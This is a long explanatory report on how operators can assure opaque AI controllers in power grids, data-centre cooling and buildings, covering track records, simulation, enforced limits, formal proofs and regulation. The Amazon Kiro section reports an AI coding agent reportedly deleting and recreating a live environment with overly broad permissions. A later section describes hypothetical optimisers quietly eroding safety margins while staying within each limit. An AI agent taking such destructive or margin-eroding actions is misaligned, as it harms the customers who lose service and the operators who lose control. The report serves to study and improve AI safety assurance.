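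A system that matters mainly in emergencies should also be judged by its chance of failure per emergency, not by its hours of operation. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that staff may go a whole career without performing them. If an AI system has handled three such emergencies correctly, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one is 63 percent, because a system with that failure rate would still handle three in a row correctly about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). After 20 successes, the bound is still 14 percent.

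According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), evidence about an AI system is valid only while its operating conditions stay materially the same. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) report such a change at a hotel. After adjusting for the heat and moisture in the outdoor air, they found that the hotel used 26 percent more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier, which caused their model of its energy use to fail a test for bias.

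The system may also change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only running the software for a long time afterwards can give confidence that it hasn't. If a controller retrains every night, each version runs for at most 24 hours, which is only enough to bound its failure rate at about 12 percent per hour.

The operator could test the retraining procedure instead, as Durán and Formanek's approach allows. A year without a bad model would then give an upper bound of 3/365 per night, or about three bad models a year. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends working out before each update which claims it affects and which evidence still applies. That is fairly easy when an engineer replaces one formula in a program, but much harder for retraining, which can change every weight in a network.

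### Simulating rare events

A grid company can't wait for a thousand severe storms to test a controller, but it can simulate them and find failures before they affect a real grid. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated power grid under attack. In a final test that the organisers had kept hidden, the controller completed 189 of the 208 episodes, a failure rate of about 9 percent.

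The simulator's own errors limit how much it can establish, however. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way of treating a model's assumptions, which is to count the system as failing whenever they don't hold. For a simulated storm, this gives:

chance of failure ≤ chance of failure if the simulator is right + chance that the simulator is wrong

If a controller survives a million simulated storms, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in simulation is at most about 3 in a million. But if the simulator seriously misrepresents one real storm in 100, the controller could still fail in about 1 percent of real storms, and simulating another million storms won't lower that limit.

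Ali and colleagues found a serious error of this kind in a simulator for hotel cooling, which they had built by looking up similar situations in past records. Opening a chilled-water valve normally uses more energy, and the raw data showed this pattern. In the simulator, however, energy use fell as the valve opened on 26 of 45 cooling units. A controller trained in it could have learned to open valves to save energy. The researchers corrected the simulator by adding physical rules and later designed a version of the controller that learns from recorded data without a simulator.

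Results in a simulator can also be a poor guide to the benefits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller that used 29 percent more energy in simulation than an idealised controller. Over two months in a real building, it controlled the temperature 68 percent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The results don't contradict each other because the baselines were different, but someone who saw only the first might never have installed the controller. The review also cites a finding that only 11 percent of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings involved a real building.

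### Replaying the past and running without authority

An operator can avoid some of a simulator's errors by replaying real events to the AI system and checking what it would have done. But as *Physical AI* (2026) explains, the operator can't determine from an unchanged log what would have happened under a different way of operating, because different actions would have changed later readings.

Replay is therefore more useful for rejecting a system than for approving it. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) replayed a week of data to a controller that saves power by switching off some of a mobile network's capacity. The paper concluded that the controller's predictions and constraints might need more work before a field trial.

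The next step is to connect the AI system to live data without acting on its recommendations, which engineers call running it in shadow. Since 19 September 2026, Ali and colleagues' controller has recommended valve positions for 104 units in a hotel while the existing controls stay in charge. The trial quickly showed that the controller kept jumping between extremes on one type of unit. The fans on those units were off 23 percent of the time, although they were always on in the earlier records. Nobody could yet calculate the energy use because a meter was faulty.

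These mistakes made no guest too hot or too cold, because the recommendations had no effect on the hotel. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether the controller would save energy or keep rooms comfortable, and Ali and colleagues don't claim that it does. A shadow trial can also miss a controller that overshoots. For example, the voltage device with *k* = 2.5 would recommend a reasonable-looking correction each time, because its errors grow only when its output changes the voltage.

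### What 2,000 clean hours can support

A few AI controllers have been tested while running real equipment. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let one run air-cooling units in a large commercial data centre. They trained it on the centre's past records, without a simulator. In a room with 11 cooling units, such a controller sets a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, or 22 values in total.

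Over a total of 2,000 hours, the controller cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21 percent and never violated a safety or operational limit. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of violations is:

3 / 2,000 = 0.0015 per hour, or about 13 a year

So the absence of violations in the trial is compatible with a true rate of roughly one every four weeks. Butler and Finelli class a rate above 1 in 1,000 hours as low reliability, and this trial was too short to rule that out. The controller may be better than that, but to show that it violates a limit less than once a year, the data centre would need three years without a violation.

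The hours in the trial weren't independent, but counting them as 83 clean days instead of 2,000 clean hours gives a bound of 3/83 per day, which is still about 13 a year. It would be a much bigger problem if the trial hadn't included a hot summer or a failed chiller, because the bound wouldn't apply to those conditions.

The energy saving is much easier to establish because it is measured every hour. Ali and colleagues estimate that a pilot in their second hotel would need four weeks to measure a 10 percent saving to within about half its size, at 68 percent confidence, and about four months to do the same for a 5 percent saving.

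### Which harms a record can cover

Whether a bound of 13 violations a year is good enough depends on what each violation costs. If fixing a warm server room costs $1,000 (an invented figure), violations could cost up to $13,000 a year, and the energy savings might easily be worth more. If each violation could cause a $1 billion blackout, the same record would allow for losses of up to $13 billion a year, so it would not justify installing the controller.

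A record can therefore be enough to assess harms that are local, fairly minor and frequent enough to measure, such as wasted energy, ordinary forecast errors or a room that gets slightly too warm. An operator has little need for an explanation of these harms, as long as it keeps measuring them and starts a new record after major changes. A record isn't enough to rule out a failure that spreads across a network, happens only in conditions the trial never included, or is unacceptable even once in several decades. Simulation can reveal some of these failures, but the value of a clean result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

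Testing takes much less time when a company has many separate sites. A cloud company with 200 independent cooling systems could show in one year without overheating that each overheats less than once in about 67 years, at least in weather like that year's. A grid company has only one grid, so it would need 200 years without a blackout to show the same about blackouts.

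## What enforced limits and proofs can guarantee

A track record can't rule out a rare failure that spreads across a network, but engineers can block some failures without waiting for a record. They can let the AI system choose only among options that other software has checked, or correct its actions before they take effect. They can hand control to a simple fallback when conditions get close to dangerous. They can also prove mathematically that the system's outputs stay within bounds. Engineers can do all of this without explaining the AI's choices, but each method depends on something that could be wrong, such as the list of checked options, a grid model or an estimate of how quickly a room heats up.

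### Choosing from a permitted list

In the simplest arrangement, ordinary software finds the options that break no rules, and the AI system only ranks them. Google's scheduling formula does this kind of ranking, so Google DeepMind calls the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". A terrible formula would waste capacity, but Borg still wouldn't put a job on a machine without room for it.

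An operator can judge how much it is relying on the AI by assuming that the AI always picks the worst option available to it. Suppose a grid company has simulated its possible switching actions and found 60 that would not overload anything. If the worst of these would raise costs by $5,000 an hour, the company can decide whether that is tolerable without understanding how the AI ranks them.

The list is valid only for the conditions in which the company checked it. Two lines may each be safe to open alone, but opening both could overload a third. Sixty actions form 1,770 pairs, so the company has to check the pairs in advance or redo the list after every action. If redoing it takes ten minutes, the AI can act only once every ten minutes.

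### Amazon's December 2025 outage

For a software agent, the list of options is its set of permissions, which determine what it can change, restart or delete. A disputed case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows why permissions matter.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They described a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

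Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In the rebuttal, it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

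A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times there had been at least two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later said it had happened elsewhere in the company, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

A similar argument followed some outages on Amazon's shopping site in 2026. Amazon said only one of them involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have". Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the staff meeting called to discuss the outages.

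Whoever was to blame in the December case, the permissions were too broad on both accounts. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, an explanation of Kiro's choice might have helped engineers afterwards, but permissions that didn't allow it to delete live systems would have prevented the outage.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This means a person again has to approve changes, and faces the same difficulties as control-room staff in catching bad recommendations. Permissions can also have gaps. For example, an agent that can't delete servers could still shut them all down if it is allowed to set the number running to zero.

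### Correcting an action before it takes effect

A list suits choices that software can count. A generator's output can be any number within a range, so engineers can instead let the AI system request a number and have a separate program change it if it would break a limit. The program needs the present state of the grid, the limits, and a model of what the action will do. For one line, the model can be as simple as:

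new flow = present flow + share × change in the generator's output

The share is the fraction of the generator's extra power that flows over this line. The rest takes other routes.

Suppose the line carries 80 megawatts (MW) and its limit is 100 MW. The AI requests 60 MW more from a generator with a share of 40 percent. The line would then carry 80 + 0.4 × 60, or 104 MW. The largest acceptable increase is (100 − 80) / 0.4, so the program cuts the request to 50 MW.

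That leaves the region 10 MW short, and a better program would look for the power from another generator. Suppose the region needs 80 MW more, and the AI requests 60 MW from the first generator and 20 MW from another whose share is 10 percent. The line would carry 106 MW. If the program changes the request to 40 MW from each generator, the region still gets its 80 MW and the line carries exactly 100 MW. But if both generators had a share of 40 percent, every split would put 112 MW on the line. The program would have no acceptable correction, so the operator would need another remedy.

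The guarantee depends on an accurate grid model. Suppose a crew has opened a parallel line, so that more of the first generator's power now takes this route and its share has risen to 60 percent. If the program still uses 40 percent, it will again cut the request for 60 MW to 50, and the line will carry 80 + 0.6 × 50, or 110 MW. Staff may be slow to notice, because the program has calculated a flow of exactly 100 MW. MISO's model had the same kind of error in 2003, when it still included a line that had disconnected. A faulty meter can cause the same overload. If the line carries 90 MW when the meter reads 80, the 50 MW request also brings the flow to 110 MW, even with the correct 40 percent share.

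Engineers can allow for such errors with a margin. If the share could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, the program can assume 60 and allow an increase of only 33 MW. The line then stays within its limit for any share in that range. But if the share is 40 percent, the line carries only 93 MW, and the generator produces almost 17 MW less than it safely could. If power from elsewhere costs $20 more per megawatt-hour, the margin costs about $330 an hour.

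### Handing over to a fallback in time

When no correction is enough, or the AI system fails altogether, a fallback can take over, as in Sha's design. The operator needs a limit, a monitor to detect trouble, and a simple controller that can return the equipment to safety. The operator must also switch to the simple controller while it can still succeed, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

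Suppose the servers in a room must stay at or below 32 degrees. If the AI turns the cooling off, the room warms by half a degree a minute. A monitor checks the temperature once a minute, and the ordinary cooling needs five minutes to take effect. The monitor therefore has to switch at:

32 − 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 29 degrees

If the monitor waited until 31 degrees, the room could reach 31.5 before the next check and 34 before the cooling took effect.

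The operator also has to know the worst heating rate. If it installs denser servers that warm the room by one degree a minute, the switching point falls to 26 degrees, and the room could reach 35 if the operator kept the old setting of 29. But an AI system that saves energy by keeping the room at 27 would never stay in control with the switching point at 26. Some faults on a power grid develop in a fraction of a second, so there may be no switching point early enough to help.

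If the fallback returns control to the AI as soon as the room drops below 29 degrees, the AI may warm it up again, and the two could alternate all day. Engineers can avoid this by returning control only at a much lower temperature, or by leaving the AI off until a person restarts it. The monitor should also have its own thermometer, because a fault in one shared with the AI would give both the wrong temperature. Staff will also want a switch for taking over themselves. Cassiadoro and colleagues list being able to take manual control of a malfunctioning tool among the conditions for control-room staff to accept it.

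### Google's cooling controller

Google's data centres have combined several of these protections. In 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. DeepMind had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a building's energy efficiency. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation wouldn't break an operating limit.

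In a test at a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. This reduced the building's energy overhead, which is all the energy used by anything other than the computers, by 15 percent. For example, a building that had used 1.20 units of energy for each unit its computers used would now use 1.17.

At this stage, people still carried out the recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff found this took too much effort and asked whether Google could get similar savings without it. By August 2018, the system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) described this as the first time Google had trusted a self-taught algorithm to manage part of its infrastructure.

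Every five minutes, the system took a snapshot of the sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the best combination that satisfied its safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight protections. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits the data centre's staff had set. A local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI violated a limit anyway, the equipment switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Staff could also return to the ordinary rules at any time.

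Some of these checks depended on the AI more than others. The AI calculated its own confidence, so it could have been confident in a bad action. The local control system applied its limits independently of the neural networks, so its check would still have worked if the networks were badly wrong. But it could block only what somebody had thought to forbid.

Within those limits, the AI could act in ways people did not expect. One of the data centre's staff was amazed that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A rule that engineers had to approve line by line might never have included this method.

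Compared with the period before AI control, cooling efficiency was 12 percent better at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow range, accepting smaller savings, but planned to widen the range later. The 30 percent and the earlier 40 percent are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much saving Google gave up by keeping the range narrow.

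All these figures come from Google, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often each check blocked an action. Outsiders would judge the AI very differently if the local system had rejected one action in ten rather than one in a million. The approach has since spread beyond Google, for example to the commercial data centre where Zhan and colleagues ran their trial.

### Proving what a network will output

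Instead of catching bad outputs, engineers can try to prove that a network never produces them. They need its weights, a range of inputs and a limit on the output. Suppose a small network reads a signal *x* between 0 and 1 and sets a battery's charging rate, as a fraction of its maximum:

charging rate = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.4)

An engineer wants to prove that the rate never exceeds 0.5. The first term can be anything from 0 to 1, and the second anything from 0 to 0.6. If she considers them separately, she can show only that the rate is at most 1, so this rough check fails to prove the limit.

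She can do better by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x* is at most 0.4, the second term is zero and the rate equals *x*, so it is at most 0.4. If *x* is above 0.4, the rate is x − (x − 0.4), which is always 0.4. The limit therefore holds for every input, including those nobody has tested. But a network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so software has to find ways to rule out most of them at once.

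Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believed was the first framework of this kind for power systems. Their networks classified the state of a grid as safe or unsafe by giving each label a score. They represented every unit with a yes-or-no variable for whether it was active, and had optimisation software find:

the smallest value of (safe score − unsafe score) over all states within a chosen distance of a given one

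Verification software either proves that the network will call every grid state in a given range safe or finds a state where the label changes. If it finds one, engineers have to work out whether the grid really becomes unsafe there or the network has made a mistake. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis made one network more accurate by retraining it on its mistakes.

The method was demonstrated on standard test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). The proof covers only the neural network's answers. If it shows that the network answers "safe" across a whole range of conditions, and the grid is actually unsafe somewhere in that range, the engineers have proved that the network is wrong there.

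By 2025 researchers had applied newer methods to larger grids and a harder task. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* covers test grids with 57 to 793 buses. During training, the researchers used quick, rough bounds to penalise a network for its worst possible violation of a limit. After training, they used a slower method that splits the problem into cases to get tighter bounds. For networks that predicted every voltage on the 793-bus grid, the results were (as fractions of normal voltage):

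| | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proven upper bound on the violation | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The bound of 53 means only that the method couldn't rule out the first network being that wrong, so the bound is useless. The second network did slightly worse in the tests, but the researchers could prove far more about it. Its worst violation lies between 0.05 and 0.35. Grid companies usually keep voltages within 5 or 10 percent of normal, so a violation of 0.35 would be severe. The researchers accept that the bound may need to be lower for widespread use.

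On the 57-bus grid, researchers proved that the neural network's voltages would never imply an overloaded line, but they couldn't prove this on the larger grids. Some of the bounds on generator output were also high, but software can cap a generator's output at its maximum. It can't cap a voltage or a line's flow the same way, because these depend on everything else on the grid, so a proof is more useful for them.

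The guarantees apply to loads between 60 and 100 percent of their nominal values, so they don't cover a heatwave that pushes loads to 105 percent. The loads are the only inputs, so a proof for one arrangement of lines doesn't cover the grid after a line trips. The guarantees also don't account for limits on how fast generators can change their output, which the researchers left to future work.

A network can satisfy every proven limit while planning for the wrong demand. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty reduced the average match between planned and actual demand at individual points from 89.5 to 84.9 percent and lengthened training from 20 to 28 hours. Real transmission grids can have thousands of buses. An operator also has to repeat the proof each time it retrains its network.

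### Proving that a controller settles

A limit on a network's output doesn't guarantee that the equipment will settle, because each output affects the next input. The voltage device that overshot settled only if the strength of its response, *k*, times the line's reactance, *X*, was below 1. For a neural controller, engineers can instead limit how steeply its output rises with the error. If that steepness times *X* is always below 1, every error will be smaller than the last. With a reactance of 0.5, the steepness has to stay below 2. If the operator also wants to allow for the loss of a parallel line, which would raise the reactance to 0.8, the limit drops to 1.25.

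A gentler controller corrects less of a disturbance that lasts. If something keeps pushing the voltage 0.04 above its target, the remaining error settles at:

0.04 / (1 + k × X)

On the ordinary line, this is about 0.021 with a *k* of 1.9 and 0.025 with a *k* of 1.2. The operator would accept slightly worse voltages every day to stay stable in the rare event that the parallel line fails.

Researchers can extend this reasoning to more complicated controllers by finding a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that must fall at every step, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) builds such conditions into the training of a neural controller for a microgrid, a small grid that can run by itself. The method separates the network's simple non-linear functions from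 its weights and bounds how those functions can respond. Training then has to find weights for which the proof holds.

Controllers that are stable on their own can become unstable when they operate together, so a proof of stability must cover the whole group. Earlier work on voltage control required each device's response to keep increasing with the error. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) shows that the devices only need to meet a condition of this kind as a group, which gives designers more freedom. The researchers tested their controllers on the microgrid of the University of California, San Diego, using data from the campus. A proof for the whole group no longer applies if a customer plugs in another supplier's device that the proof didn't cover.

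### When every limit holds and the system still gets worse

Tighter limits usually reduce performance, as they did in RAND's simulation, so operators may want to loosen them as they gain confidence. They should first check how the AI has been using the freedom the current limits allow.

An AI system that minimises cost may run equipment right up to its limit when that saves money. Suppose staff used to keep a power line at about 80 MW, although its limit was 100 MW. The unwritten 20 MW margin absorbed errors in the meters and the grid model. An AI system might run the line at 99 MW, where a 2 percent meter error, which never mattered before, is enough to overload it. An operator that relied on the old limit would have to lower it or write the margin into the rules.

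A system can also drift while every action stays within its limit. Suppose an alarm sounds when a server room is two degrees warmer than last month's average. An AI that raises the temperature by one degree a month will never set off the alarm, and after six months the room will be six degrees warmer. A fixed maximum temperature would prevent this.

A maximum is harder to set when the harm builds up across many separate decisions. Suppose a grid company lets an agent approve any maintenance request that uses no more than 1 percent of the region's remaining spare capacity. Forty approvals for the same week could use up about a third of the spare capacity (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33), even though each would pass the check. The company could cap the total, but someone first has to realise that the agent is using up spare capacity.

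## What laws, standards and regulators require

Laws, standards and regulators can restrict an operator's freedom to decide which tests and limits are enough. They can require an explanation of an AI system's outputs, evidence that the system is safe, or a person who is accountable for what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires all three in part, but only for certain systems and from December 2027. In North America, the guidance written specifically for AI on the grid is voluntary.

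### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Apart from its bans, the Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (point 2 of the Act's Annex III). The classification depends on what a system is used for rather than how opaque it is, so a completely opaque system may not count as high-risk.

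The EU narrowed its definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm DLA Piper contrasts AI that saves energy, whose failure may only reduce efficiency, with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. A controller for data-centre cooling is harder to classify because its purpose is to save energy, but its failure could let servers overheat and damage them.

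The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on draft guidelines from May 2026:

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Water and gas | Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
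| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand, or warning staff of a likely outage |

The guidelines won't be binding, but according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the authorities that enforce the Act will probably use them as a benchmark.

The European Commission leaves out outage warnings partly on the grounds that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. It doesn't discuss missed warnings, which can be worse, as they were at FirstEnergy in 2003. The Commission also leaves out forecasts of short-term imbalances between supply and demand. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but considers the link to any harm too indirect. This is hard to reconcile with the July amendment, which covers any AI whose failure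 would endanger health and safety, so the final guidelines may treat such forecasts differently.

An operator could also struggle to classify a tool that detects anomalies on a grid, because the same product might do two things that the Commission treats differently. The Commission counts the tool as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it flags anomalies for staff to check and so "enriches" their decisions.

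The examples suggest how an operator can keep an opaque system outside the high-risk class. Demand forecasting is outside because other systems handle the core safety functions, and the pipeline tool is outside because the existing safety systems work independently of it. This is close to Sha's design, in which a simple system protects the equipment from a complicated one. An operator that separates the two properly gets a safer system and fewer legal duties. But the operator has to be right that they are separate, and they wouldn't be if, for example, the pipeline's shut-off valve relied on the AI's pressure estimate.

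Railways and aircraft aren't in Annex III's list of infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that AI in these sectors could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. Even then, the Act leaves the details to aviation and rail law, so its own requirements on transparency and oversight don't apply directly.

### What a covered system has to explain

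The current text of Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*). A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the operator. The provider, usually a vendor, must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable".

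This doesn't require a readable model. Suppose a vendor sells a neural network that decides how much load to disconnect in an emergency. The vendor could state how accurate the network was in tests, warn that it does worse during ice storms, and explain what each output number means. That may be enough for the operator to interpret the output, even though nobody can follow the computation. Air traffic controllers have similar knowledge of their tools, and mostly know where those tools go wrong. A stricter authority might also want the reasons for each output, and no court will have to decide whether the law requires them until the duties take effect.

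The instructions must also list any changes to the system that the provider planned when it first assessed whether the system met the Act's requirements. This seems to allow planned retraining, although a provider may find it hard to describe in advance how a year of nightly updates will affect performance.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its relevant abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The oversight should suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so staff don't necessarily have to approve every action. These requirements can't ensure that a supervisor will catch a bad decision in time. The Act also doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and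 leaves the provider to justify the figure.

### No right to an explanation after a blackout

For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. They can find out what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision, though not how the model computed its output. But the European Commission's *Article 86* excludes every system listed under point 2, the infrastructure category. If a utility in Europe used an AI safety system to choose which streets to disconnect, a household on one of them couldn't use this article to find out why.

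The article gives no reason for the exclusion. Two possible reasons are that infrastructure decisions usually affect a whole area rather than a particular person, and that a detailed explanation could help an attacker. The first would be less convincing if a utility used smart meters to disconnect individual homes. Other laws or the utility's contract may still entitle those households to some account of what happened.

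The Act's duties for high-risk infrastructure systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and EU governments moved the date to 2 December 2027 so that standards and support would be ready. AI that forms part of a regulated product has until 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* also gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the new exclusion of AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation. If that date is right, operators would have to rely on the definition of a safety component alone for the first eight months after the duties start.

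### The final say on the North American grid

NERC sets mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in the United States and much of Canada. They require a grid operator to staff its control room with certified people and to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. They set few requirements for how assessment software reaches its results, so using an opaque model doesn't in itself violate them.

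In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC said that control-room staff should make the final decisions. The paper isn't binding, but a grid company that let an AI system act alone would still be responsible under the mandatory standards for whatever the system did to the grid. This gives the company a strong reason to keep a person in charge, but leaves it to decide how well that person must understand the system.

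### A failure rate instead of an explanation

Engineers who design safety equipment have long had a different approach, which is to set a maximum failure rate. The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. Each has one range for functions that work continuously and another for functions needed at most once a year:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if continuous | Chance of failing when needed, if rarely used |
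|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a server room would dangerously overheat once every 10 years without protection, and the operator can tolerate this once every 5,000 years. An automatic shutdown may then fail at most:

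10 / 5,000 = 1 in 500 times

That puts the shutdown in level 2. The standard doesn't set how much risk is tolerable, so the operator or its regulator has to supply the 5,000-year figure.

By the rule of three, a continuous function would need 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate even level 1 by testing alone. Software doesn't wear out as hardware does, so IEC 61508 instead requires development methods, such as careful specification, review and testing, that become stricter with each level. These methods are much harder to apply to a network that learns its behaviour from data than to a program that people write to a specification.

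The 2010 edition mentions AI only briefly, as a technique for correcting faults, and marks it as not recommended for levels 2 to 4. A designer can still use a technique that the standard advises against, but is supposed to record the reasons and agree them with an assessor.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies uses of AI by the AI's role and by how far engineers can assure the technology. The role can range from making decisions inside a safety function, through helping engineers develop one, to having no effect on safety because of adequate separation. For assurance, engineers may be able to apply existing safety standards in full, may need additional methods to fill gaps, or may have no known way to show that the technology has the necessary properties.

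The four-unit voltage controller would do well on assurance because an engineer can work out everything it does. A large language model would do badly, but this would hardly matter if it only drafted maintenance reports that nothing safety-related depended on. An operator can therefore use an opaque model in a minor role without working out how to assure it. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, so it can't settle a dispute about whether a particular model is safe enough.

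### Nuclear plants and aircraft

Nuclear regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper on AI in 2024. It sets out principles for developers but adds no requirements. Under these principles, a system needs more care if its failure would have worse consequences or if it has more autonomy. An AI tool that sorts inspection photographs for an engineer would therefore need much less scrutiny than one that adjusts a reactor's cooling. Companies must still satisfy each country's existing nuclear rules, which require them to demonstrate safety.

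The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more explanation than most regulators do. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or teams with them, and it treats explainability as a requirement for two audiences. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information to examine how a system behaves. Pilots and controllers need information that is understandable, reliable and relevant, in suitable detail and at the right moment. A full account of a computation would not meet this standard if a controller received it with only ten seconds to act.

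EASA also asks for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the finished model, so an explanation alone isn't enough. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

### Advice from the cyber agencies

The most detailed recent advice for operators comes from nine security agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI connected to physical equipment such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic systems. The agencies say that humans are ultimately responsible for safety and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

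They are less demanding about explanations. They worry about opacity partly because it makes faults slower to diagnose and systems harder to audit, which can lengthen recovery from a failure. They advise operators to explore readable models and explanation tools where possible, but consider it an open question whether such tools are good enough for industrial control.

Most of their advice concerns evidence and fallbacks. An operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If it chooses AI, it should test the system away from live equipment, log its inputs and outputs, and learn the conditions in which it fails. It should also compare false alarms with the number of real faults. For example, if 10 of 1,000 generators are about to fail, a tool that catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the healthy ones would raise about 59 alarms. Only nine would be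 real, so staff might reasonably start to ignore the tool.

CISA and its partners also want operators to limit active control by AI when no person is involved, and to set thresholds at which equipment returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They say operators' contracts should require vendors to disclose signs that an AI product can give improper advice, and should let operators switch AI features off.

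All of this is voluntary, and the agencies let operators set most of the numbers. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, the agencies set precise goals for the benefits, including 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, but require only that false alarms be "rare".

### What the operator still has to decide

These rules are hardest to satisfy when an opaque system must act faster than staff can intervene. A maximum failure rate would still be meaningful, but testing may not be able to show that the system meets it. Under the EU's definition, IEC 61508 and the 2024 technical report on AI, the easiest solution is to leave the safety function to conventional equipment and use the AI only for other tasks.

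Operators have wide freedom in how they use AI systems outside the safety function. No rule described here would stop a grid company from using an unexplained neural network to forecast demand, even if a bad forecast could cost it millions of dollars. The company has to decide how much error to tolerate, when staff should stop using the forecast, and how much of the forecast they need to understand.

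## How an operator can decide how much opacity to accept

An operator that has met its legal duties still has to choose between a system its staff can understand and one that may work better. None of the rules and guidance described so far gives a complete procedure for choosing. The procedure below combines research and engineering practice from earlier sections, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with questions about the task, then compares how much each system is worth per year, and sets a separate limit on the risk of disaster.

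### Six questions about the task

The operator should answer these questions for one specific use, such as setting the fan speeds in one building, because the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another.

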